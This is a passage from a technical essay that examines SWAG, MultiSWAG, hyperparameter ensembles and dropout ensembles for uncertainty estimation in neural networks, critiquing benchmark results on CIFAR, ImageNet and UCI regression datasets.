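With equal noise in every direction, the cloud has nearly the right shape. With noise proportional to curvature, the cloud is almost round, and its variance in the flat direction is about 110 times too small. Real networks seem closer to the second case. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) cites several experiments in which the noise near a minimum was roughly proportional to the curvature.

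Mandt and colleagues have a remedy, which is to replace the learning rate with a matrix,

H = (2S/N) C⁻¹,

where S is the batch size and C is the covariance of the gradient on a single example. Directions with little noise then get larger steps, and under the four assumptions the cloud equals the posterior exactly. But the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so it is impractical for a large network. SWAG uses an ordinary learning rate.

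Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022) arrive at the same matrix through a more rigorous analysis in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*. They study the limit of large datasets without requiring the loss to be convex. In that limit, plain SGD matches the posterior if its updates use the inverse gradient covariance and a step size proportional to the batch size divided by N.

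They also correct a claim by Mandt and colleagues that, under some conditions, averaging the weights over one pass through the data yields one true posterior sample. In the one-weight example, a pass takes ten steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, the average over a pass has a variance of 0.00038, compared with 0.001 for the posterior. Ten steps are too few for the weight to become independent of its value at the start of the pass.

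Maddox and colleagues justify SWAG partly with a theorem about the scatter of long-run averages of the weights. That scatter doesn't depend on the learning rate, and it matches the posterior's scatter when the model is correct. But SWAG measures the scatter of individual snapshots, which does depend on the learning rate, so the theorem doesn't really apply.

Ordinary training narrows the cloud further in flat directions, because it usually goes through the whole dataset before repeating an example. The batch errors then cancel out over each pass, as long as the weights have barely moved. Kühn and Rosenow derive that the cloud is round, as before, above a certain curvature, but that below it the variance is proportional to the curvature, so the cloud gets narrower where the posterior gets wider. They measured the 5,000 steepest directions of a small image network with about 137,000 weights,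 trained on CIFAR-10, and found the two regimes much as predicted. SWAG usually takes its snapshots at the ends of passes, where the cancellation is most complete, so it probably records even less of the spread in flat directions.

*Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (2026) proves a compatible result in a more abstract setting. A Gaussian can still approximate the cloud of SGD iterates when the noise is correlated in time, but the correlation changes the Gaussian's covariance.

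Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, report a more extreme pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits. The weights varied most in the steepest directions, and the variance was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of a direction's flatness. Kühn and Rosenow attribute part of this pattern to the way Feng and Tu chose their directions from a short stretch of training. However, *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse relation between variance and flatness for a two-layer linear network, so the pattern is unlikely to be only an artefact.

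### The assumptions in deep networks

Maddox and colleagues tested the theory and concluded that its assumptions fail for deep networks. They measured the gradient noise of image networks on CIFAR-100 and used it in the formula for the best learning rate. The formula gave a learning rate of at least 1, about ten times too large for practical training. It divides the number of weights by the total noise, and they suspect that the noise occupies far fewer directions than there are weights. Replacing the number of weights with the number of noisy directions might give a usable learning rate.

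The loss also curved downward in some directions. For a trained 164-layer network, the curvature ranged from 3,580 to −272. The quadratic theory has no stationary distribution in a direction of negative curvature, because the loss keeps falling as the weights move away. The assumption of constant gradient noise held up better. The total noise stayed nearly constant while the learning rate did, though this doesn't show that the noise was constant in every direction.

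They argue that the fitted Gaussian still follows the posterior locally. For the same 164-layer network, they found the directions in which the SWAG covariance was largest and plotted the loss along each. The loss rose more slowly in directions where SWAG had more variance, as it should if the Gaussian has the right shape. The loss contours also lined up well with the Gaussian in the plane spanned by the first and second directions and in the plane spanned by the third and fourth. Other combinations of network and dataset gave similar plots.

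This is evidence, but it covers very few directions. The low-rank part includes at most 20 of the millions of directions, and these are tested because training moved along them. Maddox and colleagues say SWAG probably underestimates the variance in a random direction. The plots also can't establish the Gaussian's scale, since one ten times too narrow would have the same alignment.

The plots are harder to reconcile with Feng and Tu, who found the opposite ordering. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that one might expect SWAG's variances to be inverted, and they respond with a simulation on a two-dimensional bowl where the cloud has the correct shape. But the simulation uses equal noise in all directions, and theory already predicts the correct shape in that case. The two papers also used different networks, learning rates and snapshot intervals, any of which could explain part of the disagreement.

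The cloud may never settle. According to *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), networks keep moving through weight space long after their performance stops changing, and the distance they travel grows as a power of the number of steps. Kühn and Rosenow saw steady drift over 20 passes and had to subtract it before measuring the cloud. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) adds that uneven noise and flat directions can make the weights circulate around a critical point. If the weights keep drifting, SWAG's covariance includes that drift as well as random scatter, and its size depends on how long one collects snapshots.

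Snapshots can also be too close together. At a learning rate of 0.18, the weight's position in the flat direction of the two-direction example takes over 500 steps, or more than 50 passes, to lose most of its correlation with its earlier value. Twenty snapshots, one per pass, would show on average only about 12% of the cloud's variance in that direction.

### What the Gaussian leaves out

SWAG covers only one basin. In the earlier two-basin example, it would predict either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on where the run started, and would give no sign of the other basin. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that the SWAG posterior depends on the trained solution it starts from. MultiSWAG addresses this by repeating SWAG from several starting points.

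Even within a basin, a Gaussian can fit a curved valley poorly. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x and the data require w₁w₂ = 1. The settings (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both fit perfectly, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), gives a product of 1.56. SWA's strong results suggest that valleys are usually much straighter than this over the distance training covers.

Directions that the data don't constrain are a worse problem. In the earlier two-weight example, where training never changes w₂, random starts gave that weight exactly the right posterior spread. Under SWAG, every snapshot has the same w₂ because batch noise can't move a weight that has no gradient. The samples therefore all give the same prediction for the input (1, 2), where the posterior is uncertain. More generally, if a network fits every training example perfectly and has no weight penalty, the gradient is zero on every batch and the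 cloud shrinks to a point.

*Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) describes a way around this when inferring a hidden function from indirect measurements. The method tunes the learning rate to match the posterior in the directions that the data inform, and samples the other directions directly from the prior. This would be harder in a deep network, which has no clear list of uninformed directions.

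Finally, SWAG requires a choice of scale for the covariance. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the learning rate by NLL on held-out data. Of the constants they tried multiplying the covariance by, the factor of one half already in the formula worked best. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) applies SWAG to small sets of added weights in three models that process images and text, to infer which examples were in the training data. It uses a variance scale of 2.0 for all three, although their learning rates differ by up to a factor of six, and reports that tuning the scale could improve calibration. Such tuning is sensible engineering, but a scale chosen to improve the score no longer comes from the training run or Bayes' rule.

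SWAG also fails more often on small datasets. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) fitted SWAG to 50 random draws of each dataset. With 30 training points, between 58% and 88% of runs succeeded, depending on the dataset, compared with at least 94% with 200 or more points. The paper explains that on small datasets the weights keep moving instead of settling near a minimum, which inflates the variance. The posterior should also be wide on a small dataset, but there is no reason for SWAG's width to match it.

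### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Despite these problems, SWAG did well on 2019 benchmarks. The table gives Maddox and colleagues' test NLL figures. "Tuned SWA" is the single network with averaged weights, after its temperature was tuned on held-out data. The MC-dropout figures also use averaged weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | ImageNet, ResNet-152 |
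|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.129 | 1.731 | 0.796 | 0.909 | 0.872 |
| SWA | 0.108 | 1.278 | 0.668 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| Tuned SWA | 0.106 | 1.039 | 0.613 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| MC-dropout | 0.109 | 1.187 | 0.650 | – | – |
| SWAG | 0.112 | 0.948 | 0.608 | 0.830 | 0.821 |

SWAG beat ordinary training everywhere, but most of the gain usually came from weight averaging and temperature tuning, which need only a single network. On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet, averaging the weights (SWA) lowered the NLL by 0.128, and tuning the temperature lowered it by another 0.055. SWAG's NLL was only 0.005 lower than that of tuned SWA. The gap was larger with VGG-16, and on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet, SWAG was worse than plain SWA. Accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, SWA scored 78.6% and 78.9% with the two architectures, and SWAG scored 78.6% and 79.1%. Expected calibration error was 0.020 and 0.028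 for SWAG, and 0.019 and 0.018 for tuned SWA. But SWAG did not need held-out data to tune a temperature.

The case for SWAG is stronger on unfamiliar images. Maddox and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on STL-10, which has similar classes but images from another source. With WideResNet, the NLL was 0.871 for SWAG and 0.971 for SWA with a tuned temperature. With VGG-16, it was 1.140 and 1.408. The temperature tuned on familiar images was apparently too low for the new ones, but any method that made less confident predictions might have improved on it as well.

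They also trained a network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared its predictive entropy on those classes with its entropy on the other five. On a measure of the distance between the two sets of entropies, SWAG scored 3.31, ordinary training 3.14 and MC-dropout 3.04. They say that SWAG and dropout did best, but their own figures put ordinary training ahead of dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg think that SWAG's confinement to one basin limits how well it can detect unfamiliar inputs, and its small lead over ordinary training here is consistent with that.

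Whether SWAG beat a deep ensemble depended on the number of networks in the ensemble. For the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, SWAG had an NLL of 0.660, an ensemble of three networks had 0.692, and an ensemble of five had 0.648. The ensemble of three was more accurate than SWAG, at 82.1% against 79.9%, so its worse NLL must come from poorer calibration. Maddox and colleagues tuned temperatures only for single networks, and tuning the ensemble's temperature might well have brought its NLL below SWAG's. SWAG's clearest advantage was that it needed only one training run.

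## MultiSWAG and hyperparameter ensembles: averaging over several choices

SWAG samples many networks from one basin, and a deep ensemble takes one network from each of several. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed in 2020, does both. It trains K networks from different random starts, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each one, and mixes the Gaussians equally:

q(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ N(θ; θ̄ₖ, Σₖ).

In Farina and colleagues' notation, this approximates a double average over starts and late steps,

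p(θ|D, h) = ∫ [ lim(t→∞) (1/(t − τ̄)) Σ δ(θ − A_h^τ(θ₀)) ] p(θ₀) dθ₀,

where the sum runs over τ from τ̄ to t. The K runs stand in for the integral over θ₀, and each Gaussian stands in for the average over steps. To make a prediction, one draws S networks from each Gaussian and averages all KS outputs.

The framework suggests that averaging over more choices should give better estimates, but there is a reason to expect diminishing returns. Let B be the variance between runs of their mean predictions, and let W be the average variance within a run. The sampling variance of the final average is then

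B/K + W/(KS).

Extra samples from each run shrink only the W term. Suppose B is 0.09 and W is 0.01. Two runs with one sample each give a variance of 0.050. Taking 20 samples from each run lowers this to 0.045, while doubling the number of runs instead lowers it to 0.025. With enough runs, one sample from each suffices, because stopping each run at a random late step already samples from the double average.

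Real deep ensembles differ from this because their members usually finish training with a small learning rate, so they sit closer to the bottom of their loss basins than SWAG's samples do. Adding SWAG therefore changes the distribution that the ensemble averages over, which could help or hurt regardless of the number of runs.

MultiSWAG doesn't correct the weighting of the basins either. In the two-basin example, its average would still be about 0.67 instead of 0.38.

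### Corrupted photographs

Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They trained a small 20-layer residual network on clean images, varied the number of training runs, and drew 20 networks from each SWAG Gaussian. With ten runs per method, MultiSWAG averaged 200 networks and the deep ensemble averaged ten.

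MultiSWAG typically had a much better NLL than the deep ensemble when there were few runs or when the corruption was severe. Under heavy Gaussian blur, its NLL was still clearly better even with many runs. On mildly corrupted images, the advantage was mostly limited to small ensembles, as the variance formula would suggest.

They also tested MultiSWA, which keeps only the averaged weights from each run and so needs no more forward passes than a deep ensemble. It also beat the deep ensemble, though with ten runs its NLL was worse than MultiSWAG's. Some of MultiSWAG's gain therefore comes from averaging the weights within each run, which involves no sampling. Some of the rest could come from lower confidence, since networks tend to be overconfident on damaged images and almost any extra spread would help.

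Wilson and Izmailov also studied double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get wider. They trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 after shuffling 20% of the training labels. Single networks showed a large bump in test error, SWAG reduced it, and MultiSWAG with ten runs removed it. They attribute this to averaging over several basins, and the bump did shrink as they added runs. But they compared MultiSWAG only with single networks and single SWAG models, so a plain deep ensemble might have removed the bump as well.

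### Hyperparameter ensembles

Random starts and late steps leave the training recipe unchanged. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, vary the recipe as well. Their method, called a hyper-deep ensemble, has four steps:

1. Draw many hyperparameter settings at random and train a network with each.
2. Choose up to K of these networks with a greedy search on validation data.
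3. Retrain each chosen setting from K random starts.
4. Run the greedy search again on the resulting networks.

For the larger image networks, 100 hyperparameter settings were drawn. Each consisted of six weight penalties, one for each block of the network, and an amount of label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.

The greedy search begins with the best single network. It then repeatedly adds whichever network most improves the score of the whole ensemble, and it may add the same network more than once. It stops when nothing helps or the ensemble is full. Suppose there are three candidates and two validation images, and the candidates assign these probabilities to the correct classes:

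| Candidate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.511 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.522 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.655 |

The search picks A first. Adding B would raise the NLL to 0.516, because B makes the same mistake as A and is slightly worse. Adding C lowers it to 0.471, although C is the worst candidate on its own. Adding A again lowers it to 0.462, and after that no addition helps. The final weights are 2/3 for A, 1/3 for C and zero for B. Taking the two best candidates, A and B, would have given an NLL of 0.516. Wenzel and colleagues compared the two strategies on small networks and found that the greedy search was more accurate.

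The table gives test NLL for single networks and for ensembles of four. ResNet-20 is a small residual network, and the WideResNet is a much larger one.

| Network and dataset | Single network | Deep ensemble | Hyper-deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.262 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 1.178 | 0.971 | 0.925 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.811 | 0.661 | 0.652 |

Varying the hyperparameters helped, but much less than going from one network to four. The clearest gain was for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.2%. Results on unfamiliar images were mixed. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.912 to 0.915, but it fell from 0.972 to 0.967 for images of house numbers.

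Wenzel and colleagues also separated the two kinds of variation on smaller networks. With three copies of LeNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-100, varying only the start gave an NLL of 2.334, varying only the hyperparameters gave 2.259, and varying both gave 2.211. Hyperparameters appear to matter more than starts, but the comparison favours them because the greedy search chose the hyperparameter ensemble from 50 candidates, while the deep ensemble's starts were not selected. A fairer test would train 50 networks with the best setting and choose three of them in the same way. This might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, because differences in accuracy between runs of one recipe are mostly luck on particular images.

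### Why selection is not integration over p(h)

Integrating over a fixed p(h) gives each setting a weight chosen in advance. The greedy search instead sets the weights from validation data, and most settings get zero weight. The result is therefore not an estimate of ∫ (prediction under h) p(h) dh, even though the candidates were drawn from p(h).

The search looks for a good combination of settings, much like Yao and colleagues' cross-validated weights or the equal vote in Minka's circles. It doesn't estimate the Bayesian average, which would weight each setting by p(h|D), according to how well it explains the data on its own. In the example, B gets no weight even though it explains the validation images better than C does.

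Selecting which networks to average makes it safe to search a wide range of hyperparameters. For the small networks, Wenzel and colleagues allowed weight penalties from 0.001 to 1,000, and some of these settings will produce useless networks. Suppose half the draws give networks that assign 0.01 to each of 100 classes, while the other half assign 0.7 to the correct class. A plain average of all the networks assigns 0.355 to the correct class, so the NLL rises from 0.36 for the good networks alone to 1.04. Farina and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing learning rates from a narrow range around a good value, which amounts to selecting in advance.

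One drawback is that the spread of the ensemble no longer has a clear meaning. The search keeps members because their errors cancel on the validation set, so their disagreement doesn't measure how uncertain we should be about the right weight penalty. The method also needs held-out data, and if the validation set is small, the search could pick combinations that do well on it by chance.

A cheaper version in the same paper, the hyper-batch ensemble, comes closer to treating hyperparameters as unknowns. Its members share most of their weights, and each has its own range of hyperparameters. Training adjusts those ranges to minimise

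average validation loss − τ · (entropy of the hyperparameter distribution).

The entropy term keeps the ranges from collapsing to a point. If the distribution over h could take any shape and the network's response to h were fixed, the minimiser would be proportional to exp(−L(h)/τ), where L(h) is the average validation loss. When L is the NLL on N images and τ = 1/N, this is the posterior for h given the validation data and a uniform prior. Wenzel and colleagues used τ = 0.001 for their larger networks and had about 2,500 images for tuning, so each image would get 0.4 of its normal weight. This is a reasonable, slightly cautious posterior, but they then use only the mean of each member's range to make predictions, which discards the uncertainty they fitted.

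With four members, this version had an NLL of 0.678 for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, against 0.661 for four separate networks. It had 73 million parameters, about half as many as the four networks combined. Its members were much worse individually, with an average NLL of 0.904.

### Local sampling in larger ensembles

Giving every ensemble member its own local distribution adds another choice to average over. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) tested whether this improves ensembles of any size, using image classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sentiment classification of film reviews, and prediction of molecules' energy. For each pairing of a dataset with a network design, it trained 30 networks and combined random subsets of 2, 5, 10 or 20.

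The paper added local structure in three ways. SWAG fits a Gaussian over all the weights. The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the last layer, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss, and keeps the other layers fixed. The third method starts from that last-layer Gaussian and learns a normalising flow, a transformation that brings its shape closer to the posterior's. Every ensemble with local structure used 200 samples in total, so an ensemble of 20 SWAG models drew ten networks from each.

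These are the test NLLs on CIFAR-100. The dropout networks are a separate comparison, because dropout changes training itself.

| Training runs | Plain | Averaged weights (SWA) | SWAG | Last-layer Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.942 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.807 |
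| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.797 |

For a single network, every method beats ordinary training. By five runs, the plain ensemble does better than all the sampling methods, and by 20 runs the gap is clear. The pattern is similar for a larger network on CIFAR-10, where SWAG lowers the NLL from 0.215 to 0.146 with one run but raises it from 0.120 to 0.127 with 20.

This probably happens because sampling makes predictions less confident, which corrects an overconfident network but harms an ensemble whose confidence is already low enough. Diminishing returns can't explain it, because they would make the methods converge rather than cross. Nor can too few samples, since the scores had levelled off by 200 samples.

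The calibration figures support this. On CIFAR-100, a single SWAG model was 74.4% accurate with a calibration error of 0.020, so its average confidence can't have been much above 76%. Averaging several models can't raise average confidence, because the highest probability in an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the members' highest probabilities. But it does raise accuracy. The ensemble of 20 SWAG models reached 79.4%, so it had to be underconfident by about three percentage points or more, and its calibration error was 0.079. Plain ensembling reduced calibration error from 0.066 to 0.049 because the individual models were overconfident.

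Tuning contributed to the problem. In the paper, SWAG's learning rate and the Laplace prior were chosen to give each network the best validation score on its own, so the local spread was fitted to single networks rather than to the ensemble. Shrinking the local Gaussians later improved the ensembles in almost every case on the CIFAR datasets. For SWAG on CIFAR-10 with five or ten runs, an intermediate width beat both full-width sampling and the plain ensemble. So a little local spread can still help if it is tuned for the whole ensemble.

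The paper also used validation data to set each run's weight in the average on the two CIFAR datasets, and the weights came out almost exactly equal. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's use of equal weights as a practical choice, but it is little evidence that the basins have equal posterior mass, because networks trained with the same recipe predict about equally well however wide their basins are.

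Molecules were a partial exception, because with 20 runs SWAG still beat the plain ensemble, with an NLL of −3.382 against −3.356. (The NLL can be negative for a continuous outcome because a probability density can exceed 1.) But averaged weights alone did even better, at −3.424, so the benefit probably came from moving the centre of each member's weight distribution.

Ensembles of 10 and 20 runs with local sampling still usually had a slightly higher AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs than plain ensembles, but a worse NLL on familiar data. The best method varied from one dataset to another. Local sampling could be worthwhile for someone who mainly wants to flag unfamiliar inputs.

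### More averaging and better estimates

A theorem supports the expectation that more averaging helps. If the model and prior are correct, averaging over the full Bayesian posterior gives the best expected NLL of any prediction based on the same data. The theorem does not guarantee this for an average over training outcomes, each surrounded by a Gaussian whose width is chosen for convenience.

The convexity of the NLL doesn't guarantee that averaging samples from a Gaussian will improve on the network at its centre either. It guarantees only that the averaged prediction's NLL is no higher than the samples' average NLL. Suppose the network at the centre gives the correct class a probability of 0.80, and two samples around it give 0.85 and 0.65. The averaged prediction is 0.75, with an NLL of 0.288. This is lower than the samples' average NLL of 0.297, but higher than the centre network's NLL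 of 0.223.

These results don't contradict Wilson and Izmailov's, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* notes. Wilson and Izmailov found the largest gains with few runs or severe corruption, and the 2025 paper also found gains with few runs. It didn't measure NLL on corrupted images, where a large ensemble may still be too confident and extra spread may help.

### Ensembles of dropout networks

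Another combination averages over starts and dropout masks. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, train K dropout networks from separate starts and keep the masks on at prediction time. With θₖ for the trained weights of network k, the distribution over weights is

q(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_ω p(ω) δ(θ − θₖ ⊙ ω).

They also try DropConnect, which drops individual connections instead of whole units, and a version that randomly swaps between two trained sets of weights.

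Balabanov and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using K separate networks lowers it by log K, which is only 3.0 for 20 networks. Random masks lower it by up to log 2 per unit, or about 693 for a layer with 1,000 units. This strongly favours masks, but they also worsen the fit to the data, which raises the divergence. Balabanov and colleagues caution that an approximation with a low divergence can still miss important parts of the posterior, and that the divergence doesn't directly track accuracy or calibration.

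On CIFAR images, they report that dropout ensembles came closer than plain ensembles or MultiSWA to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a simulation of the posterior that takes a lot of computation. But in the 2025 comparison, 20 dropout networks did worse than 20 plain ones on CIFAR-100. Both findings can be true, because the distribution closest to the posterior need not have the lowest NLL when the model or prior is wrong. Dropout ensembles did better than plain ones on film reviews, with an NLL of 0.381 against 0.388, and on molecules. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* suggests that dropout may simply have regularised those networks better during training.

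### Training runs and forward passes

The table compares costs for ensembles built from five final networks or five runs. Storage counts one full set of weights as 1.

| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MultiSWA | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MultiSWAG, 20 samples per run | 5 | 100 | 110 |
| Dropout ensemble, 20 masks per run | 5 | 100 | 5 |
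| Hyper-deep ensemble, 50 settings tried | 70 | 5 | 5 |

MultiSWAG requires a lot of storage because each run keeps a mean, a set of variances and 20 deviations. Prediction takes as much compute as it does with a plain ensemble of 100 networks, so MultiSWAG reduces compute only during training.

Even that saving depends on the training procedure. Wilson and Izmailov say that MultiSWAG takes no longer to train than a deep ensemble, but the 2025 paper collected snapshots after training had finished. For its smaller image network, this added 100 passes through the data to the initial 100, repeated for each of 21 learning rates. Those extra passes would have been enough to train more than 20 additional plain networks.

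Anyone who tunes hyperparameters has to do many of the hyper-deep ensemble's 70 training runs anyway, and a deep ensemble that used the same search would need 54. Wenzel and colleagues found that the retraining step added little on their small networks. Using all 70 runs for random settings and selecting once did almost as well, and it is easier to implement.

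## The 2021 test of the averages on regression data and CIFAR-10

Farina and colleagues tested whether averaging over more training choices gives better uncertainty estimates. They used nine small regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, on subjects such as house prices, concrete strength and power station output. On each dataset they trained networks with one hidden layer and compared seven averages: over dropout masks, over late training steps, over random starts, over each pair of these, and over all three. The masks came from MC-dropout at a rate of 0.01, the steps from SWAG, and the starts from ensembles of five networks.

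On Boston housing, a dataset of house prices for 506 neighbourhoods, the NLL was 13.1 with masks alone, 6.0 with steps alone, 5.7 with starts alone and 3.0 with all three. The full combination was the best of the seven on six of the nine datasets. The exceptions were energy (the energy efficiency of buildings), naval (the propulsion of a ship) and yacht (the resistance of sailing yachts).

A score of 3.0 is poor for Boston housing, and the cause probably also explains most of the trend. The results therefore probably support the framework less than they appear to, even though each average seems to add uncertainty that the others miss.

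### The missing noise term

Farina and colleagues take the predicted variance to be only the spread of the sampled networks' outputs, with no term for noise in the outcome. If every network learned the true relation between neighbourhoods and prices exactly, the predicted variance would be zero, but real prices would still vary around the prediction.

Suppose the predicted variance v is the same for every test case, and let E be the mean squared error. The average Gaussian NLL is then

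½ log(2πv) + E/(2v),

which falls as v grows until v equals E. The source of the extra variance makes no difference to the formula. For example, let the noise have variance 8 and let the error in the network's estimate of the true function have variance 1, so that E is 9. A method that gets the epistemic part exactly right predicts a variance of 1 and scores 5.42. A method that overstates the epistemic variance four times scores 2.74, and one that overstates it nine times gets the best possible score, 2.52. Under this formula, the correct answer to "how uncertain are we about the function?" loses to a badly inflated one.

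A second set of runs, limited to 40 passes through the training data, fits this explanation well. On Boston housing, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) rose slightly, from 2.80 for starts alone to 2.91 for all three averages, but the NLL fell from 6.5 to 2.8. If the predicted standard deviation were the same for every neighbourhood, these NLLs would correspond to standard deviations of about 0.8 for starts alone and 1.8 for all three. Both are well below the typical error of nearly 3, so even more spread would have lowered the NLL further.

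No averaging is needed to beat a score of 2.8. Giving every prediction of the starts-only ensemble the same standard deviation of 2.80 would score about 2.45, even though this forecast contains no information about where the network is more or less certain.

This explanation is an inference from the paper's printed formula and its tables. The code could have included a noise term that the formula leaves out, but scores of 6 and 13 would then be hard to explain. It's also possible that the full combination does estimate epistemic uncertainty better. We would expect the same trend in NLL in either case, so the trend can't be used to decide between them.

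The score of 13.1 for masks is especially weak evidence about MC-dropout. This benchmark usually gives the hidden layer 50 units. At a dropout rate of 0.01, a mask keeps all 50 with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Most passes would therefore use the same hidden units, so the outputs would barely vary.

### The same design with and without learned noise

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already tried the no-noise design in the supplement to their deep ensembles paper. They trained networks on squared error, used only the disagreement between them as the predicted variance, and compared this with a single network that outputs its own noise variance. These are the NLLs after 40 passes through the data:

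| Dataset | Five networks, disagreement only | Ten networks, disagreement only | One network, learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 10.61 | 2.55 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 6.70 | 1.61 |
| Kin8nm (a robot arm) | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 |
| Naval | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 |

The single network has no epistemic uncertainty, but it wins easily on six of these seven datasets. Its score on Boston housing is better than the 3.0 that Farina and colleagues got from all three averages together, although the two papers' training set-ups differ. Better predictions can't explain the win, because its RMSE on Boston housing was higher, at 3.17 against 3.09 for the five networks without learned noise.

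They also checked coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval, on a much larger dataset of songs and their release years. For the five networks without learned noise, the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes. If the errors were Gaussian, the predicted standard deviation was about a fifth of what it should have been. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also recommends checking coverage, and suggests plotting it against confidence at many levels.

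Going from five networks to ten lowered the NLL a great deal in the table, while the RMSE hardly changed. The likely reason is that five outputs sometimes nearly coincide by chance, which makes the predicted variance tiny and the penalty enormous. If the outputs are M independent Gaussian draws with true variance s², then the average value of 1/v is

M / ((M − 3)s²).

This is 2.5/s² for five networks and 1.43/s² for ten, so the penalty should fall by a factor of about 1.75 when going from five networks to ten. On the four datasets with the highest NLLs, the observed scores fell by factors of 1.6 to 1.8.

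In the 2021 comparison, adding masks or steps to an ensemble probably has the same effect as adding a small noise term. When five networks happen to agree, the spread within each one keeps the total variance away from zero, so even a small spread could lower the NLL a lot.

### Energy, naval and yacht

The three exceptions also partly fit this explanation. If a dataset has very little noise, leaving out the noise term has little effect, and extra spread can easily make the predicted variance too large.

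Naval is the clearest case. Its data come from a simulator, and in the table above the five networks without learned noise do as well on it as the single network with learned noise.

The evidence for the other two is less direct. Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained MC-dropout for 4,000 passes through each of nine UCI datasets and tuned its settings. Compared with the original, much shorter runs, RMSE fell from 1.66 to 0.54 on energy, from 1.11 to 0.67 on yacht, and from 0.01 to 0.00 (rounded) on naval. It fell by 20% on kin8nm and by less than 10% on each of the other five. Training can't remove noise in the data, so most of the original error on energy, and at least a good part of it on yacht, came from networks that hadn't finished fitting.

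Energy doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since disagreement alone scored very poorly there in the 40-pass runs. But those networks still had an RMSE of 1.61, and when all five are wrong in the same way because they stopped training early, their disagreement doesn't reflect the error they share. The explanation works for Energy only if the main 2021 runs trained long enough to remove most of that shared error.

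### Scores from the original papers

The papers that introduced or popularised the three methods all included noise in their regression tests. Gal and Ghahramani added the constant 1/τ and chose τ by validation log-likelihood. Lakshminarayanan et al. and Maddox et al. trained networks to output a variance for each input. The table gives their log-likelihoods as NLLs and adds the longer, tuned dropout runs by Mukhoti et al. The last column shows the single network that Maddox et al. compared with SWAG.

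| Dataset | MC-dropout | MC-dropout, long training | Deep ensemble | SWAG | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.47 | 2.54 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 2.93 | 3.06 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Kin8nm | −0.95 | −1.14 | −1.20 | – | – |
| Naval | −3.80 | −4.45 | −5.63 | −6.71 | −6.57 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
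| Protein | 2.89 | 2.87 | 2.83 | – | – |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

On Boston housing, the original scores for deep ensembles, MC-dropout and SWAG lie between 2.41 and 2.47, but in the 2021 test they ranged from 5.7 to 13.1. The large differences between the methods disappear once each has a noise term.

The gain from averaging also becomes small. For Boston housing, each of the original papers allows a comparison with and without it:

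- Turning dropout off raised the NLL from 2.46 to 2.59.
- Using one network instead of five raised it from 2.41 to 2.55.
- Using a single network instead of SWAG raised it from 2.47 to 2.54.

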